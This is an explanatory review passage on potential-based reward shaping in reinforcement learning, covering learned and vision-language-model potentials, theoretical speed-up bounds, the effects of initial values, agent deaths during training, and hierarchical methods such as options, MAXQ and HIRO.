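A designer who can't name subgoals can have the program learn a rough value function and use that as the potential. Marthi (2007) built a simplified model of the task from some initial episodes, solved it, and used the resulting values for shaping. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, removed the need for a model. Their agent learns Q-values on a fine grid and, at the same time, state values V(z) on a coarser one. Each coarse cell z covers many fine cells, and V(z) is the potential of every fine cell in z.

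When the agent leaves coarse cell z after t steps and enters z′, the program moves V(z) towards r + γᵗV(z′). In the corridor, two coarse cells could cover cells 0 to 2 and cells 3 to 5. Value would then get from the goal to the start in two updates instead of six. The fine values would still determine the agent's final behaviour.

Grześ and Kudenko tested this on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Reaching the right-hand hill earned a reward of 1, and reaching the left-hand hill earned −1. The table compares the total reward Sarsa collected with and without shaping after the same number of episodes.

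| Fine grid | Episodes | Sarsa | Sarsa with learned potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | About 47,000 | 1,500 | About 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the size of the grid, as one would expect if the coarse values help mainly by letting value propagate back from the reward in fewer steps. But the coarse values are zero until the agent earns its first reward, so this potential can't help the agent find the goal for the first time.

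Grześ and Kudenko's other method starts with an optimistic model of a maze, in which there are no walls and every move succeeds, and uses the values from that model as the potential. The model improves as the agent explores. They designed this method for R-max, an algorithm that treats unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding until the agent has tried them often enough.

A task with many continuous variables, such as a ball's position and velocity, can be difficult to divide into coarse cells. *Online Learning of Shaping Reward with Subgoal Knowledge* (2021) uses subgoals to define the stages instead. All states the agent visits before reaching the next subgoal belong to the same stage, and the program learns a value for each stage. The designer only has to name the subgoals, and the learned values replace the fixed increase of η.

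An even simpler choice is the agent's own current value estimate. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set Φ = ηV, where V is the agent's latest estimate and η is again a number the designer chooses. Unlike Grześ and Kudenko's coarse values, which the program learns from task rewards alone, this V comes from rewards that V itself has already shaped. Each change in V therefore changes the rewards from which the agent learns V next. In general, according to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner is remains unresolved. For their own method, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning with a table converges if

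−1 < η < (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

With γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005. The experiments on 40 Atari games used six values from 0.5 to 10, all at least a hundred times the proven limit, and the best value was chosen for each game. Scores then improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but got worse in six. Because η was chosen from the same runs that were reported, the gains would probably be smaller in new runs.

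It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better guidance, since the agent's own estimate contains no new information about the task. For TD(0) learning of state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that their method is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third of their size. Their Atari agents learned Q-values, for which the effect is more complicated.

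### Potentials from a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can supply outside knowledge about what progress looks like. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) first save images of a robot exploring. They then give the model random pairs of these images with a short description of the goal, and prompt it to identify what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is closer to it.

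A neural network then learns a score for each image. The program trains it so that

probability of preferring image A to image B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

matches the model's choices. The potential is

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−score))

and is zero wherever an episode ends. For example, images with scores of 0 and 1 have potentials of 0.45 and 0.66. With γ = 0.99, moving from the lower to the higher gives a shaping reward of about 0.20. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, so that the combined reward for entering a goal that ends the episode stays positive. As new preferences arrive, the program retrains the network and recalculates the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

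Müller and Kudenko used models with 8 or 16 billion parameters, which run on a single graphics processor, on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. On 10,000 image comparisons per task, the models' accuracy was 75% for opening a microwave, 70% for turning on a stove burner, 60% for a light switch, 59% for pressing a button and 55% for opening a window. For a drawer and a door, accuracy was slightly below the 49.5% that a model would get by always choosing the same position. In the four tasks where they used the larger model, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders.

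Even so, the learned potential improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the drawer and door tasks. In the button task, it led to the best policy faster than a detailed hand-designed reward. Adding the learned scores directly to the reward interfered with learning in three tasks. Language models can also write reward code, but the resulting rewards lack this protection unless they take the potential form.

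Label accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between tasks. Learning was slower and less reliable for the microwave task than for the button task, even though its labels were more accurate, because it involved more complex movements and surroundings. Each method had only five training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### When a subgoal is wrong or out of order

In Okudo and Yamada's method, subgoals count only if the agent reaches them in the listed order. If the agent finds a shortcut that misses the first subgoal, reaching the second does not raise the potential, and the agent has to learn from the task reward alone. Reaching a subgoal that is in the wrong place does raise the potential, so the agent may detour to it until it learns that doing so doesn't increase the task reward.

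The results with random subgoals suggest that placement matters. About 65% of the random subgoals lay on an optimal route in the four-rooms task and about 20% did in pinball, which may be why they worked almost as well there as subgoals chosen by people. In the robot-arm task, none lay on an optimal route, and learning was slower with them than without shaping, although that difference was not statistically significant.

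Reward machines can allow subgoals to be reached in more than one order. To build a bridge in one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent needs iron and wood, in either order, before using a factory. With γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 1, the values of the machine's states are 0.81 with neither material, 0.9 with either one and 1 with both. A designer can also make the machine ignore an event that comes too early or, if the order is essential, end the task. But the machine defines the task reward as well as the potential. If the designer wrongly requires gold, the agent has to collect it to get the task reward, and shaping won't correct the mistake because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

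Learned values need no list of subgoals, but they can still mislead the agent. If a coarse cell covers both sides of a wall, both sides get the same potential, and the agent has to learn the difference from its fine-grid values. Misleading potentials are a more serious problem for R-max, because a potential that is too low can stop it from exploring a good route. Grześ and Kudenko's program therefore restores the optimistic assumptions for rarely tried actions when the agent stops learning about new ones.

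To test the effect of wrong guidance, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct preferences a chosen percentage of the time. In the door task, learning became clearly faster once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse early in training than agents given only the sparse reward, but they still learned the task eventually, even when every preference was wrong. They even ended up ahead of the sparse-reward agents, perhaps because any changing potential makes an agent explore more widely. Some of the benefit in the other tasks may therefore have come from extra exploration rather than from the model's knowledge of the goal.

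## Does potential-based shaping speed up learning, and is it safe during training?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged for any choice of potential. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem therefore doesn't establish that shaping helps an agent learn. Suppose cell 0 of the corridor has a potential of 1,000 and every other cell has 0. Walking to the goal is still optimal, but by Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if its Q-values in cell 0 started at 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to step left into the wall nearly 700 times before the value of that move fell to about 1.

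### How far ahead the agent must look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward horizon to explain the benefit of shaping. A task has horizon H if, in every state the optimal policy may visit, comparing all the ways of acting over the next H steps reveals the best first action, and the gap in return between the best way and the others is large enough to stand out from the noise.

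In cell 0 of the corridor, the agent has to look six steps ahead. With two actions per step, it has 2⁶ = 64 sequences to compare, and only one of them reaches the goal. If the potential equals each cell's true value, the agent only has to look one step ahead and compare two actions.

Laud and DeJong prove a bound for an algorithm that tries every plan of length H from a state until it is confident of the best first action, then marks the state as known and moves on. The number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with H, so shortening this horizon can greatly reduce the number needed. That number grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that matter to a good policy, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states. However, the designer has to supply H, and the bound doesn't cover standard methods such as Q-learning.

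The experimenters tested Q-learning separately, on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They either gave the shaping reward after every action or averaged it over intervals of 5 or 15 actions and gave the average at the end of each interval. The walker took 1,400 episodes to reach an average of 11 metres with shaping after every action, 2,700 with 5-action intervals, 4,500 with 15-action intervals, and 7,000 with no shaping. This is good evidence that delay slows learning, but the experimenters had chosen a shaping reward they already knew worked well.

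### How much exploration a potential can save

Other analyses measure speed by regret, which is the total return an agent loses over its training episodes because it isn't yet behaving optimally. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved an upper limit on regret for an agent that starts with a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's true value V*. They assume that for some number β of at least 1,

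V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

This makes βṼ(s) an upper bound on the state's value. The algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds on a standard method that explores by adding a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions. UCBVI-Shaped caps value estimates at this bound and gives smaller bonuses to actions that lead to states with low estimates.

For example, suppose an agent at a junction can earn 10 by going right, and Ṽ is 4 for the passage on the left. If β is 1.5, the left passage is worth at most 6. The exploration bonuses keep the agent's estimate for going right at 10 or more, so once its estimate for going left falls close to 6, it stops going left and no longer visits any rooms it can reach only through that passage. If β is 3, the limit is 12, and the agent has to explore the left side properly.

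With episodes of N steps, A actions and T episodes, the main term of the regret limit is proportional to

N × β × (largest Ṽ) × √(states not ruled out × A × T)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The corresponding limit without Ṽ counts every state. Ruling out half of the states would therefore lower this term by about 29%, and lower ceilings would reduce it further.

The proof assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the ceiling is never too low. More importantly, UCBVI-Shaped doesn't add differences in Ṽ to the reward, so the result shows how much exploration a rough value estimate can save, but doesn't prove that potential-based shaping saves as much. In simulations where Ṽ was the true value with random errors, the algorithm gained most in a maze where the agent started in the middle and the goal was on one side. It gained much less in a single corridor, where all exploration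 led the same way.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, proved a limit for potential-based shaping itself, combined with a form of Q-learning that also uses exploration bonuses. No single reward may exceed 1, and the potential must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ N

A potential that is too high works because it keeps the true values of the shaped task, V* − Φ, at or below 0. An agent whose Q-values all start at 0 is therefore optimistic about everything it hasn't tried. For actions that the potential shows to be clearly poor, the upper bound on regret grows with N⁵ instead of N⁶. In a 100-step task, this makes that part of the bound 100 times smaller. Learning may not be 100 times faster, because the bound may be far above the actual regret, and the other actions keep the N⁶ term.

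Li and colleagues calculate such a potential from recorded behaviour. The potential can be misleading if the demonstrator knew something the agent can't observe. In one example, a walking robot's true value is 5.0 when it is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. A competent demonstrator can sense which step size will restore balance. Standard methods estimate a value of 10 in both states from this demonstrator's data, so shaping wouldn't encourage stability. With data from an incompetent demonstrator, they estimate −23 when unstable and −42 when stable, so shaping would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

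Their method assumes the best possible outcome whenever the demonstrator took a different action from the one it is evaluating. With both sets of data combined, it gives 9.0 and 9.5, which are too high but differ by the right amount. They also tested it in windy gridworlds with lava, using recordings of demonstrators who could sense the wind. Potentials calculated without the correction drew agents towards a route that was risky for anyone who couldn't tell when the wind had dropped, which slowed learning. Agents with the corrected potential found the safe route efficiently. In a windy grid without lava, the correction made little difference.

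Another result limits how much any potential can help. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) measures a task's difficulty by its costliest trip between two states. A trip's cost is the expected reward the agent gives up along the best route, compared with earning the maximum on every step. Potential-based shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two. Suppose a trip costs 10 and the trip back costs 2. Shaping can lower the first cost only by raising the second, because the round trip still costs 12, so the best it can do is 6 each way. Even if the trip back cost nothing, the best would be 5 each way, half the original maximum. The measure covers travel in both directions in tasks that go on indefinitely, so larger gains are still possible for an agent that only has to reach one goal.

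### Starting values and the first updates

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start in the wrong place. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the first time an agent tries an action, when every Q-value still has the same starting value Q₀. The target is r + F + γQ₀, so the action's value rises only if

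r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, it rises when the agent moves to a state with higher potential and falls when the agent moves to one with lower potential.

Suppose the corridor's potential equals each cell's true value. If all Q-values start at −1, an action's first update raises its value when the shaped reward is above −0.1. In cell 0, stepping right gives a shaped reward of 0 and stepping left into the wall gives 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.590 = −0.059, so trying either action raises its value. If the agent happens to step left first, that action's value rises above the −1 of the untried step right, and a greedy agent keeps walking into the wall. If all Q-values start at 1, the shaped reward must be above 0.1 to raise a value. Both values then fall, and the agent has to try both actions repeatedly before it can tell which is better.

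Müller and Kudenko found the same problem on a 25 × 25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The potential was each state's true value under the best policy, and the agent explored at random 5% of the time. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become consistent, because untried actions looked as good as ones it had found to be optimal. A fourth starting value solved this. They report it as 0.01, but their explanation requires a value slightly below 0, so that an optimal action's value rises as soon as the agent tries it.

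Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding the same constant to the potential of every state except terminal ones changes the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount. The constant that cancels the mismatch is

r / (1 − γ) − Q₀

where r is the usual task reward per step. In the corridor with starting values of −1, the constant is 1, which has the same effect as starting at 0.

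On another grid, they used a potential based on distance to the goal and tried different shifts with each starting value. When the only task reward was for reaching the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. When the task reward was −1 per step, agents with the matching shift either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, that shift is −20. The potential is zero when an episode ends, so ending an episode anywhere adds about 20 to the reward, even when time runs out. Some agents kept returning to a place where an episode had timed out.

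The shift also affected learning with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, only two of the tested shifts let agents solve the task reliably, and the one that cancelled this penalty worked best. In Cart Pole, where each step with the pole balanced gives a reward of 1, shifts in one direction sped up learning, while shifts in the other reduced performance to almost nothing.

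### Straight-line and shortest-path potentials

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports 160 training runs in two small navigation tasks, with the main comparisons registered in advance. The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the other, through the only gap in a line of either wall or lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for arriving sooner, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

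The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and uses a learned value function to estimate how good its actions are. Both potentials start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. The experiments also tested a plain bonus, which rewards getting closer in a straight line but does not penalize moving away.

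The table gives the area under the success curve, averaged over ten runs. The area is 1 for an agent that succeeds in every test from the start of training and 0 for one that never succeeds.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Not tested |
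| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | Not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) but much clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, most failures late in training were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent hadn't crossed the line of lava. The agents needed help finding the gap, which the shortest path runs through. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the narrower view.

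None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. An agent could step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again, and collect up to 0.118 each time it stepped forward. Repeating this six-action loop gives a discounted total of about 2, more than the agent can earn by reaching the goal.

The shortest-path potential also had a serious failure. In the wall task with the narrower view, three of its ten runs never learned and went round in loops, although all ten runs without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting, which shows up when the shaping reward is split into two parts:

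F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second is added on every step, depends only on the agent's new position, and is positive when the potential is negative. With γ = 0.99, an agent that turns on the spot at the start gets 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, while an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets only about 1.1 in shaping rewards. With discounting, the totals are 0.96 for turning on the spot and 1 for reaching the goal, so reaching the goal is still better. But PPO learns from rewards over short stretches, and the program also rescaled the rewards, so the undiscounted amounts could affect learning. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than those that reached the goal.

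To test this explanation, the experimenters added 1 to the potential, which turned the per-step bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the bonus can't be the whole cause. The remaining possible causes are the rescaling of rewards and the difficulty of learning shaped values from a narrow view. The experimenters tested neither, and they chose the shifted potential after seeing the first results.

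The potentials also use a map that the agent can't see. The experiments don't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of the map, which the designer could have given directly to the value function instead.

### Evidence from simulated robots

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. The task reward already gave feedback at every step, mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body 0.6 metres high and holding the leg joints in a regular posture. They gave these rewards either directly or as differences of potentials, and ran training ten times for each version.

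The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the versions with direct rewards or no added rewards, and it reached a slightly higher task reward. Its results varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for no added rewards. It was also easier to tune, because it was far less sensitive when the experimenters changed the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its usual value. Agents with large direct rewards sacrificed the task to collect them. This happened especially with the reward for staying upright, which conflicts with running because a running body naturally leans and sways.

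Without added rewards, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, which probably kept it from falling early in training but made fast turns difficult. Both forms of added reward corrected this gait. A potential can therefore help an agent avoid settling on a poor gait, even though it doesn't change which gait is best.

Jeon and colleagues, however, changed the formula by setting γ to 1 in the shaping reward while keeping 0.99 for learning, because training was otherwise slower and less stable. With a positive potential and γ = 0.99, a robot that simply holds a good posture is penalized by 1% of its potential at every step. Small improvements can also be penalized. Under Müller and Kudenko's formula, a potential of 0.5 has to rise by more than 0.005 in a single step for the shaping reward to be positive. A robot that chooses actions 100 times a second may rarely improve that fast.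 Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty but gives up the guarantee.

More recent results show a larger effect on speed, but not for every potential. *MAPL* (2026) learns rewards for robot locomotion from preferences based on several criteria. In four tasks, removing the potential differences made its agents learn more slowly and finish with much worse performance. Adding potential differences to two competing methods often made training unstable or caused it to stop improving early. The paper suggests that the rewards those methods learned or generated were too poorly structured to make good potentials.

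### Dying while learning

An agent can do a lot of damage before it learns the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar counted how many episodes ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps.

| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

These counts weren't among the preregistered comparisons, but the difference for the straight-line potential is large with both views. The difference follows from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. The potential is negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raises it to 0. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava there gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has little reason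 to prefer the step towards it.

The optimal policy still avoids the lava. Every episode that ends in lava or at the goal has the same discounted total of shaping rewards, which is 1 because the potential starts at −1. An agent that dies collects the rest of this total at once instead of on the way to the goal. The two returns differ only in the task reward, which is 0 for lava and positive for the goal. But the agent may die many times before it learns that surviving is worth more.

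Subtracting 0.118 from the straight-line potential in every cell next to lava did not speed up learning, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53.3% before. The agent loses about 0.117 when it enters one of these cells, but gets 0.118 back if it then steps into the lava. The lower potential also discourages the agent from using the gap, which is next to lava too.

A positive potential would instead penalize the agent for stepping into lava, but also for entering the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used their shifted potential only in the task without lava, so they didn't measure whether it would prevent deaths.

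Potential-based shaping cannot add a prohibition that is missing from the task reward. Suppose an agent can take a completely safe 20-step route or a 10-step route with a 5% chance of falling into lava. Under this task's reward and discounting, the safe route is worth 0.78 and the risky one 0.84, so the risky route is optimal. It stays optimal under shaping because any potential shifts both values by the same amount. If the designer considers the risk unacceptable, the task reward has to reflect that. A penalty of 2 for entering lava would make the safe route better here. The designer could also use a separate rule that blocks dangerous actions, which would protect the agent during training as well.

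Shaping can also make an agent too cautious when it has to obey safety rules. In a gridworld with such rules, *RECREG* (2026) tested potentials calculated from a reward machine. With these potentials, the paper's own method became slightly less stable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Another method ended up with the safest possible policy, which earned no task reward.

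## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning pass value through subgoals?

A potential gives an agent earlier feedback on its progress, but the agent still learns and decides one action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning groups actions into longer units, such as "go to the doorway", so that value can pass from one subgoal to the one before it in a single update. The task reward is unchanged, but the agent usually needs a separate reward to learn each unit.

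### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as having three parts: the set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and the probability of stopping on reaching each state. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can compare single actions and longer options by their Q-values.

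Suppose an agent starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′. The update is

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[ r + γᵏ max over o′ of Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o) ]

Here r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected while the option runs, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The factor γᵏ discounts the value of the next state for the k steps the option took. With k = 1, the formula is ordinary Q-learning.

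Suppose the corridor agent has two options, one that walks from cell 0 to the doorway and one that walks from the doorway to the goal. With a learning rate of 1, the first option's value stays at 0 in the first episode because the doorway's value is still 0. The second option's value becomes 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, since the reward arrives on its third step. In the second episode, the first option's value becomes 0.9³ × 0.81 = 0.590, the true value of cell 0, which one-step TD learning took six episodes to reach. With a learning rate of 0.1, cell 0 reaches half its true value after 17 episodes with options, compared with 57 for one-step TD learning.

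Three-step returns pass value back just as fast here, but their targets include any exploratory detours. An option's return contains only steps that its own policy chose, and the option runs until the doorway even if a slippery floor makes the trip take ten steps. The comparison leaves out the experience needed to learn to walk to the doorway.

Under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, the update converges to the best values an agent can achieve by choosing among its options. If the options include every ordinary action, these are the true optimal values.

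Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the speed-up on a grid of four connected rooms. Each room had two options, each leading to one of its two hallways. A planning program with a model of the grid updated the value of every state in repeated sweeps. With the goal in a hallway and only single steps available, the region of accurate values grew by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, it covered the adjoining rooms after one sweep and the whole grid after two. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the program needed both single steps and hallway options, because the hallway options alone could never reach the goal. Value spread cell by cell until it reached a hallway, then room by room, and the values were close to correct everywhere after four sweeps.

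The basic update teaches the agent nothing about an option until the option ends. Sutton and colleagues therefore proposed intra-option learning, which uses each single step to update every option whose policy would have taken that step:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[ r + γU(s′,o) − Q(s,o) ]

U is Q(s′,o) if the option continues in s′, and the value of the best option available in s′ if it ends there. They proved that this converges for options with deterministic policies if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent doesn't have to execute the options to learn their values, and in the four rooms it learned them from random single steps. But inside each option, value again moves only one step per update, so the agent learns more from its data but value has to pass through a longer chain of updates.

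An agent can also leave an option early. In another example, the agent had to cross an open area using seven landmarks, each with an option that led straight to it. The best route that visited each chosen landmark took 600 steps. When the agent switched options as soon as another had a higher value, it cut the corners and needed 474 steps. The best possible route took 425. Sutton and colleagues proved that switching in this way never lowers the expected return. Even if an agent reconsidered at every step and never finished an option, the options would still be useful because they make the values faster to compute.

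So far the options' policies have come from the designer, but the agent can also learn them. For each option, it can assign a value to each place where the option may end, such as 1 for the intended hallway and 0 for the other exit, and run Q-learning on that small problem. Sutton and colleagues' agent learned all eight hallway options this way while wandering at random. These subgoal values only train the option's policy, and the values of the main task still come from the task reward.

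### Splitting a task's value into parts

In the simplest use of options, there are two levels and the lower one is fixed. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, allowed any number of levels and had the agent learn all of them together. The designer specifies which subtasks each task can use and when each subtask ends. For a parent task i, the value of choosing subtask a in state s is

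Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

V(a,s) is the reward the agent expects to receive while subtask a runs, starting from state s. C(i,s,a), the completion value, is the reward it expects to receive from the end of that subtask until the parent task i is finished, discounted back to the start of the subtask. The agent can split V(a,s) repeatedly in the same way until it reaches single actions.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. It has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another. Every action costs 1, and a successful delivery earns 20. The whole task consists of two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third one, Navigate. Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi and the destination is seven moves from there. The value of the state is then a sum of four numbers:

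- −1 for moving north
- 0 for completing Navigate, because the taxi has arrived
- −1 for completing Get, which still requires picking up the passenger
- 12 for completing the whole task, which is 20 minus seven moves and putting down the passenger

The total is 10. Only the last number depends on the destination, so the agent can reuse the others for every trip that begins the same way. It also needs to learn Navigate only once, for both Get and Put.

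MAXQ's savings depend on what each subtask can ignore. Plain Q-learning has to store 3,000 values for this task. MAXQ would need 14,000 if every subtask tracked everything, but only 632 if Navigate ignores the passenger, Get ignores the destination, and so on. Dietterich compared the methods on a harder version, in which the taxi sometimes slipped sideways and the passenger changed destination 30% of the time. MAXQ with these simplifications reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, while plain Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. Without the simplifications, MAXQ converged more slowly than plain Q-learning, so dividing the task into subgoals was not enough to speed up learning in this experiment.

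Plain Q-learning eventually outperformed the strict hierarchy, because a taxi in the middle of one subtask was slow to respond when the passenger changed their mind. Dietterich fixed this by gradually letting the agent reconsider its subtask at every step, much as Sutton and colleagues' agent took shortcuts between landmarks.

Discounting makes the split less effective. Without discounting, the value of completing the task after Get depends only on where the passenger is and where they want to go, which gives 16 combinations. With discounting, that value also depends on how long the taxi takes to reach the passenger, and therefore on where the taxi starts.

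A reward can also occur at the wrong level of the hierarchy. Suppose the taxi can run out of fuel, which brings a penalty of 20. Navigate's value function can predict this penalty only if its state includes the fuel level, which would make the subtask much less simple. Dietterich has the designer assign the penalty to the top level, which decides when to refuel. He left open how a program could make such assignments by itself.

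### The nearest exit can be the wrong one

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then walk to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, with no discounting. Exit A is two steps away and leaves ten steps to the goal. Exit B is four steps away and leaves five. The designer creates one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal from outside. If the first subtask assigns both exits the same value, the robot takes A, the closer exit, and the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 9.

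This policy is recursively optimal, meaning each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because a policy that leaves by B fits the same hierarchy and collects more of the task reward.

The learning methods differ in the kind of optimality they reach. With a fixed set of options, Sutton and colleagues' update converges to a hierarchically optimal solution. The robot learns to choose B if it has separate options for A and B. If its only option is "leave by the nearest exit", the best it can do is 12 steps, so a hierarchically optimal policy can still be a poor one. Parr proved a similar result for a method in which the designer writes a partial program and the agent learns to make the remaining choices. Dietterich's algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges only to a recursively optimal policy.

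The convergence proof works upward from individual actions. A subtask's behaviour changes while the agent is still learning it, so the parent task initially learns from misleading data about where the subtask ends and how long it takes. Once the lower policies settle, the parent's learning problem is stable and its values can converge. The learning rates must meet the usual two conditions, and the agent must keep exploring, but at a decreasing rate. It must also break ties in a fixed order, because two equally good policies for a subtask may end in different states.

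The robot would choose correctly if the subtask accounted for what happens after each exit. Ending at A should be worth −10 and ending at B −5, which gives totals of −12 and −9. If the designer guesses these values correctly and allows every action within the subtask, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. Dean and Lin's method learns these values by repeatedly solving the whole hierarchy and updating the guesses. According to Dietterich, this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In his own experiments, he gave the desired endings a value of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100.

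MAXQ-Q keeps a subtask's extra rewards out of the main task's values by learning two completion values for each choice. It uses the first, which includes the extra rewards, to choose actions within the subtask. It passes the second, which counts only the task reward, up to the parent task.

A careless definition of success for a subtask can keep a robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the subtask for the room with the goal counts as successful if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks out. The subtask for the room it enters then sends it back, and the cycle repeats forever.

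Settling for recursive optimality lets the agent learn a subtask once and use it anywhere, because the best way to carry out the subtask doesn't depend on what comes next. The taxi can use the same Navigate subtask for every passenger. If the agent took later rewards into account when learning a subtask, it would need a different policy for each later destination.

Shaping can also be used inside such a hierarchy. In *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and Toni (2015) added potential-based rewards to MAXQ-0, the simpler form of Dietterich's algorithm, which has no extra rewards for how a subtask ends. They proved that the combined algorithm converges under certain conditions. In their experiments, it significantly outperformed MAXQ-0 when the potential was helpful and could still converge when the potential was misleading.

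### Subgoals chosen by a higher-level policy

Both approaches need a designer to list the subtasks. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the lower level can instead aim for any state the upper level names. HIRO is a well-known example, from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018). As *SHIRO* (2022) explains, HIRO's upper level picks a new subgoal every c steps, in the form of a desired change g in the state. The upper level receives the task reward. The lower level receives

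reward = −(distance between s + g and s′)

where s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it. If a robot at position 0 gets the subgoal +5 and moves to position 1, the remaining subgoal becomes +4 and the reward for that step is −4. The lower level therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the task reward is sparse, and the upper level makes only one decision for every c steps of the lower level.

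Learning from old experience is difficult because the result of requesting a given subgoal changes during training. Early on, a request for +5 from position 0 may get the robot only to position 2. The replay buffer stores that result with the reward that followed. Once the lower level has improved, the same request takes the robot to position 5, and the stored record is wrong. An upper level that kept learning from it would underestimate what its subgoals can achieve.

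HIRO corrects the record by replacing the old subgoal with one that would make the current lower level behave as the earlier lower level did. In this example, the new subgoal would be about +2, and the upper level can then learn correctly that a subgoal of +2 leads to position 2. In the original experiments, this correction helped significantly, though agents trained without it could also do quite well.

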